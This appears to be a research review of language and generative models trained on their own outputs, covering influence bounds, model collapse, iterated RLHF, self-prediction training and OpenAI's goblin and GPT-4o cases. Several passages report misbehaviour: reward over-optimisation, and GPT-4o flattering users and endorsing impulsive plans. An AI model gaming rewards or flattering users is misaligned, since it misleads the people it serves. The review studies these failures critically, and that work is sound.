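At $\alpha=0.1$, the bound after 100 rounds allows a gap three quarters as large as the optimization effect, and at $\alpha=1$ it rules out almost nothing. The bound grows roughly logarithmically only while $\alpha(1+\ln N)$ is well below 1, although Liu and colleagues describe the growth as logarithmic without this condition. The true gap could be far smaller than this upper bound.

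The assumption about step sizes is the main restriction. Without it, the more general form of the theorem multiplies one factor per round. If the sampling effect can add up to 1 per cent to the optimization effect in every round, the bound on the relative gap is 1.7 after 100 rounds. If it can add up to 10 per cent, the bound is about 13,800. With constant steps, the general bound therefore permits the exponential growth that Hu and colleagues described, but it does not prove that it occurs.

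The published settings list a single learning rate for each task and mention no schedule of this kind. The theorem also requires the product of $\eta_0$ and the curvature to be below 1. On Ant, each round passes over the data 20 times, which takes at least 20 gradient steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 per step and a measured curvature of 2,400, the product is at least 4.8. Ant's training also used the Adam optimizer, while the theorem assumes plain gradient steps. The theorem therefore does not explain the observed agreement between the two estimators on Ant.

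A second theorem bounds the error of the full RL-IF estimate compared with an actual deletion. It assumes a cap on the learning rate that is inversely proportional to the number of rounds, so the cap for a run of 100 rounds is a hundredth of the cap for a run of one round. Under this assumption, no shift can grow by more than a factor of about 7.4, however many rounds there are. The theorem therefore doesn't cover long runs in which the learning rate doesn't shrink as the number of rounds grows, where compounding would be a concern.

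### The toxicity experiment

Liu and colleagues' only test on a language model is the GPT-Neo experiment, in which a classifier rewarded less toxic responses. In each of the 300 training rounds, the model wrote 64 continuations of 30 tokens and then took 32 gradient steps. RINSE worked in windows of two rounds and discarded 10 per cent of the samples. The researchers measured toxicity with a second classifier, on prompts from a different dataset, to check that the model had not merely learned to exploit the first classifier.

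RINSE reached a given level of test toxicity more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter by Hu and colleagues, even though each of its steps took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary training step. At equal toxicity, its text was at least as fluent and varied as the ordinary model's. These results show that the scores can help select useful training data.

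These results do not measure the sampling effect in a language model. RINSE used RL-IF-opt throughout, and the experiment did not include the full estimator or reruns in which a deletion changed the later rollouts. A filter can also succeed by finding enough harmful samples, even if it estimates their long-term influence poorly.

One could measure the feedback directly by deleting a batch of rollouts from an early round and running both the frozen-data and the resampled counterfactual. The average difference between the resulting models would be the sampling effect of that batch, and repeating the comparison after 2, 10 and 100 rounds would show whether the effect grows or fades. The main obstacle is the number of reruns. The robot experiments needed 9,600 per task to assess influence over only two rounds, although deleting whole batches with a large expected effect would need fewer.

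## Language models trained on their own output, in experiments and in deployment

The simplest loop uses no reward signal. A developer samples from a generative model, adds the samples to a dataset and fits the next model to it. If a trait becomes more or less common, the cause must be sampling noise, imperfect fitting or the real data in the mix. Selection by people, a retrained reward model and a public release each add possible causes, which are harder to separate.

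### Retraining on generated data

In 2023, Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. reported that generative models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output, an effect known as model collapse. Bertrand et al. proved a version of it for a normal distribution that is repeatedly refitted to samples drawn from the previous fit. The expected standard deviation shrinks by a constant factor every round, so the model ends up producing a single value. With 100 samples a round, the factor is about 0.9975 and the expected standard deviation halves in about 275 rounds. Larger samples slow the collapse but don't prevent it, because nothing restores any variety that a round happens to lose.

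Real data can restore it. Suppose that every round's dataset contains the same real data plus $r$ generated samples for each real one. Let $d$ be the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the best model that the architecture allows, $c$ the curvature of the log-likelihood at that model, and $L$ a bound on how fast this curvature changes from one data point to the next. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a model that starts close enough to the best one will converge to it if

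$$r\left(1+\frac{Ld}{c}\right)<\frac12 .$$

If the architecture can fit the real data exactly, then $d=0$, and the condition holds as long as generated samples make up less than a third of the dataset.

In that case we can also calculate $\nabla G$ from the formula $-H^{-1}K$. Let $F$ be the average of the score multiplied by its own transpose. The real and generated data together give $H=(1+r)F$, and only the generated data respond to the model, so $K=-rF$. Therefore

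$$\nabla G=\frac{r}{1+r}\,I ,$$

which is the generated share of the dataset. It is below 1 for any finite $r$, so near the best model the loop contracts if there is any real data at all. Bertrand and colleagues present their condition as sufficient and leave open whether it is necessary. When the architecture fits the data exactly, it isn't.

The researchers tested the theory on image models, using CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles) and 70,000 photographs of faces. Every model got worse when it trained only on generated images. A diffusion model called EDM remained stable on CIFAR-10 even when half the dataset was generated, but on the faces it was stable only with less than one generated image for every two real ones. With every mixture tested, EDM's images became more varied and less faithful to the real ones over successive rounds of retraining, while another type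 of model showed the opposite trend on CIFAR-10. A trait can therefore shift even when a general measure of quality stays stable.

Developers can also keep the generated data from every earlier round. In a simple example, a neutral trait starts at 50 per cent in a pool of 100 real samples, and each round adds 100 samples from the current model. Because the pool keeps growing, each new batch changes the model less than the last. The trait's final share varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, whereas training on only the latest batch always ends at 0 or 100 per cent. The first generated batch accounts for about 39 per cent of the variance in the final share, compared with 1 per cent when each batch replaces the previous one. Keeping old data therefore prevents collapse but also preserves random variation from the first few rounds.

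### Hardt's stable signals

Hardt asks what retraining converges to when the model has more influence on the data than anything else does. He assumes that the average outcome is $\alpha f^*+\beta h$, where $h$ is the deployed model's prediction, $f^*$ is a signal that no model affects, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their strengths. Retraining with squared error and a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large predictions then gives

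$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges whenever $|\beta|<1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence for feedback of any strength. The limit is a positive multiple of $f^*$, which works as well as $f^*$ for a ranking system because it puts the items in the same order.

In the running example at $\varepsilon=1.5$, a penalty moved the stable point from −2 to +2, which Anagnostides and colleagues treated as a warning. In Hardt's terms, +2 is the better answer because it has the same sign as the signal.

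Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90 per cent on the model's ranking and 10 per cent on the quality of the items. With repeated retraining, the ranking eventually reflects quality. But each round removes only a tenth of the starting model's remaining influence, so 35 per cent is left after ten rounds, and it takes 44 rounds to fall below 1 per cent.

For language models, Hardt assumes that each refit exactly reproduces the next-token probabilities in its training data. If a constant share of that data comes from a fixed source, the model behaves like an anchored trait. If the developer instead keeps all the old data and adds fixed amounts of real and generated data each round, the model's distance from the fixed source falls more slowly, roughly as $t^{-a}$ after $t$ rounds, where $a$ is the real share of each addition. With $a=0.1$, doubling the number of rounds reduces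 the distance by only 7 per cent. These theorems assume unlimited data, and Hardt did not test them on a language model.

One of his results could help with attribution without anyone having to delete data or deploy altered models. When retraining follows a fixed linear rule, researchers can calculate both the strength of the feedback and the outside signal from three consecutive models. Suppose the models' flattery rates are 60, 40 and 30 per cent. The second change is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5, and the outside data must contain $(30-0.5\times40)/0.5=20$ per cent flattery.

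The method is precise only when the rates change a lot between rounds, though. If each rate has a standard error of one percentage point, the estimate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.09. Three rounds later, when the rates are 25, 22.5 and 21.25 per cent, the standard error is about eight times as large. The calculation also fails if the outside data or the strength of the feedback changes between rounds, or if a reward favours the trait.

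### People who select the outputs

When people choose which outputs to keep, their preferences act as a reward. Zhao and colleagues allow these preferences to be noisy and differ from person to person. In each round, a person sees $K$ outputs and keeps one, and the developer mixes the kept outputs with reference data. Choosing from $K$ candidates can make an output at most $K$ times as common. If reference data make up more than $1-1/K$ of the total, they dilute the kept outputs by more than the choice can amplify them. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop then has a single limit, and that a small change in people's preferences shifts this limit only slightly, which is not true without reference data.

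The threshold is 50 per cent reference data when people compare pairs and 75 per cent when they choose from four, but much less may be enough. In the earlier example of a rewarded trait, 10 per cent was enough to give a single limit, although its level depended heavily on the reward.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, also let people's preferences change, moving a little towards the model's current output after each round. With no reference data, the model can end up permanently producing only one kind of output, which people prefer to everything else. This can happen with any kind of output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and people's preferences. With enough reference data, there is again only one possible limit.

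They tested this on image models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, simulated users selected 5,000, and the model trained on the selected images, mixed with real ones in some runs. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes and the model trained only on selected images, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent. When the users initially preferred cats, cats became the dominant class instead. When 90 per cent of the training data was real, all ten classes stayed near 10 per cent in both cases.

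These runs reveal little about changing tastes, because the simulated users changed slowly. Each round moved their preferences 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still had 82 per cent of the weight. A fixed preference for aeroplanes would have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues also found that faster adaptation left the basic pattern unchanged. Comparing aeroplanes with cats in effect changes the reward in every round, and it shows that the reward determined the winner.

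The theorem about reference data doesn't explain the stable runs either. Even with almost no selection, it requires generated data to make up less than a sixth of the total. For selection as strong as the experiment used, the theorem's constants allow only about one generated sample in ten billion, but the runs were stable with one in ten. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

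The composition of the reference data mattered as well as its amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 per cent of the output. When the reference data had equal numbers of all ten classes and half the training data was generated, each of the four made up only 5.9 to 7.7 per cent. Reference data chosen to protect these classes kept all four above 8 per cent even when 67 per cent of the training data was generated.

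If people's tastes change substantially, an early batch of outputs can affect the final model by changing the later reward. A test that reran the loop with the original ratings would miss this effect. To detect it, researchers would need new ratings from people who had seen only the changed model's outputs, which is hard to arrange once a product has been on the market.

### Iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback

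In iterated RLHF, developers try to use the loop to correct the reward model. A policy trained against a fixed reward model eventually over-optimises it, which means its scores keep rising while its responses get worse by the standard the reward model was meant to learn. Wolf and colleagues tested whether retraining the reward model on the new policy's responses reduces this problem.

The researchers used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy, first training it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). A 7-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, replaced human judges. In each of four iterations, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a small reward model learned to predict its choices. Comparing the small model's scores with the gold model's gave an exact measure of over-optimisation. The researchers varied three parts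 of the procedure and ran most versions with eight random seeds.

| What they varied | Options | Result after four iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | latest iteration only; a fixed-size sample from all iterations; everything so far | using everything worked best, and the other two were close to each other |
| Reward model | latest only; average or minimum of all models' scores; average of their parameters | little difference with 70 million parameters, but combining scores helped more with 160 million |
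| Starting policy for each iteration | SFT model; a blend of earlier policies; the last policy | starting from the SFT model was the most robust |

Over-optimisation shrank, mostly in the first three iterations, but some remained in every version. In the first iteration, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model in KL divergence. By the fourth, policies that started from the SFT model still had a positive score at that distance.

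The advantage of using all the preference data may come more from its amount than its variety. By the fourth iteration, the combined dataset was four times as large as the latest one, and a fixed-size sample from all four iterations did only slightly better than the latest data alone.

The comparison of starting policies is the most useful for identifying what caused the over-optimisation. Policies that continued from the previous iteration over-optimised again in the second, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the SFT model improved each time, although both groups retrained the reward model in the same way. The damage from the early iterations therefore persisted in the policy's parameters after the reward model that caused it had been replaced.

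Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety. After long training, the policy gives nearly the same response every time, so a better reward model has little variation to score. Blending in earlier policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

Restarting also changes the reference for the KL penalty, which keeps each policy near its own starting point, and the preference data, because restarted and continued policies produce different responses. The experiment measures the total effect of carrying a policy forward, with all later data sampled afresh, but it doesn't separate how much each of these changes contributes. The gold model's standards also stayed fixed throughout, whereas those of human judges might change.

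### Models trained to predict their own behaviour

A model can also learn from records of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether language models can predict how often they will do things such as misuse a tool or lie under pressure. In their test of sycophancy, a model answers exam questions and the user then objects to its correct answers. The model has to predict how often it will give in on each exam subject.

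Without training, the models' predictions of their own behaviour from a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour, across nine evaluations and twelve models. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a given model far better, with a correlation of 0.53. Developers therefore still need to measure a trait rather than ask the model about it.

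Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to make the predictions they were trained on, but the training also changed their behaviour. A tuned model could therefore accurately describe how it behaved before fine-tuning but not how it behaved afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. It is a small-scale example of performative prediction, because learning the prediction changes the behaviour being predicted.

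Repeating the measurement and training may or may not make the model's description of itself accurate. Suppose a model gives in 30 per cent of the time, and that after training on a label of $y$ per cent it gives in $12+0.4y$ per cent of the time. Training on the label 30 lowers the actual rate to 24. Measuring again and training on 24 lowers it to 21.6, and further rounds bring it close to 20, where training on the label no longer changes the rate. But if every round of training lowered the rate by six points regardless of the label, the model's description of itself would always be six points too high.

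On-policy labels come from measuring the current model throughout training. Training may still change what the model has to report, but the labels lag by at most the updates made since the last measurement. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) uses this approach to train models to report on their internal states instead of their behaviour. One task uses a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. The model has to name the expert that ranked highest for a particular word in a particular layer. Each layer has 256 experts, so guessing would rarely succeed.

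Geiping argues that stale labels, besides adding errors, train a model to guess. If a label describes a state that the current model no longer has, the model can't use that state to find the answer and can reduce its loss only by guessing from the text. Geiping reports that models trained with labels from the current weights learned to report several kinds of internal state without losing other capabilities.

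Labelling these tasks takes little compute, because a single pass through the model shows which expert it used. Measuring a behavioural rate takes much more. Estimating a 30 per cent rate of giving in with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 525 conversations, and on-policy training would have to repeat them as the model changed. The approach is not limited to internal states, since Geiping mentions work by Guo and colleagues that evaluates on-policy training for behaviour.

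The same caution applies to experiments on where a trait came from. Researchers who train a model to report a trait have to measure the trait again afterwards, because the training may have changed it.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a trait spread in deployed models. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to look for verbal habits. A safety researcher had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers and asked for them to be included in the search. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit seemed harmless, and OpenAI found a likely cause only after the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

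One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". The system prompt for this personality described a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

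That comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because the Nerdy prompt itself encourages whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask about different things. Separating these influences would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the prompt, then repeating the test on a version from before the personality training. OpenAI did, however, use the traffic figures to work out where to look.

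OpenAI next examined the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

The audit is the best evidence of selection because it holds the task constant. It estimates whether a component of the reward favoured the trait in a single round, which corresponds to the sign of $s$ in the model of a rewarded trait. The published figure counts datasets, not the size of the advantage, so we cannot use it to calculate how fast the habit should have spread. It also does not show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured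 the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the output again would distinguish the two, but OpenAI does not report such a test. The distinction matters little for the spread of the habit, since a trait can become common by accompanying something that is rewarded.

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the words also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. It concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, which is consistent with how neural networks share parameters between prompts. The absolute rises may still have been very different. If the rates of goblin mentions differed as much in training as they did in ChatGPT's traffic, the rate rose about 78 times as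 much with the Nerdy prompt as without it.

The parallel rise could also have happened because some other part of the training favoured creature words in both conditions. To rule this out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model from the same starting point without the Nerdy reward, drawing new rollouts in every round (a persistent removal under the resampled counterfactual). If the words had then stayed rare in both conditions, the Nerdy reward would have been necessary for their spread. OpenAI reports no such run, which would be very expensive for a large model.

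Outputs from one model also became training data for the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playful style also rewards some outputs containing the verbal habit, the habit becomes more common in later rollouts, and some of those rollouts enter the supervised fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

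The habit could have passed to GPT-5.5 through the creature examples in its training data, but finding them does not show how much of it did. Retraining GPT-5.5 on the same data without those examples would measure their effect. For the fine-tuning stage, this would be a frozen-data counterfactual, because the other examples, which earlier models had written, would stay the same. Even a large effect would not make the creature examples the original cause of the habit. They were in the data because a reward had made the habit common in an earlier model.

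OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the release of GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers fell. Retiring it removed a prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged, so the drop confirms that the prompt brought out the habit but doesn't show how the model learned it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so by then the habit no longer depended on the prompt.

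GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the fine-tuning examples, the reward or both could explain the increase. When employees noticed the goblins in early tests of GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them, which again changed the output but not the model.

For a lasting fix, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training data that contained creature words. Together, these changes should work whether the habit came mainly from the reward or from the recycled outputs. But testing a model trained with both changes would not reveal which one mattered, and OpenAI's post gives no results for such a model. Separating their effects would take at least two more runs, one with only the reward removed and one with only the data filtered. Filtering alone might fail, since reinforcement learning could bring the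 words back from a very low level. If only the reward were removed, the recycled examples could keep the habit going, as happens with a trait that has become neutral.

The audit supports attributing the habit to a component of the reward, together with a starting model that already used such words occasionally. None of this evidence concerns individual episodes. A few early rollouts may have helped determine that the habit involved goblins and not, say, dragons, but the audit compares large groups of outputs and cannot identify those rollouts.

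### GPT-4o and user ratings

OpenAI designed the reward in the goblin case, but in an earlier case part of the reward came from users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained it in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

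OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI's own models had written the rated answers, the deployed model had shaped the data behind the reward. In a complete loop, OpenAI would then have collected ratings of the sycophantic model's answers and trained on those too. It withdrew the update quickly, so the public saw little more than one pass.

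Withdrawing the update restored the previous model, which shows that the update as a whole caused the change in behavior. But the update combined several changes, each of which OpenAI said had looked beneficial on its own, so the withdrawal does not show whether the ratings were responsible. The direct test would be to train the update again without the ratings and with everything else the same. Even if that removed the sycophancy, the ratings might not be the only cause. OpenAI's explanation was that the balance between the two rewards mattered, so the same ratings with a smaller weight might have done no harm.
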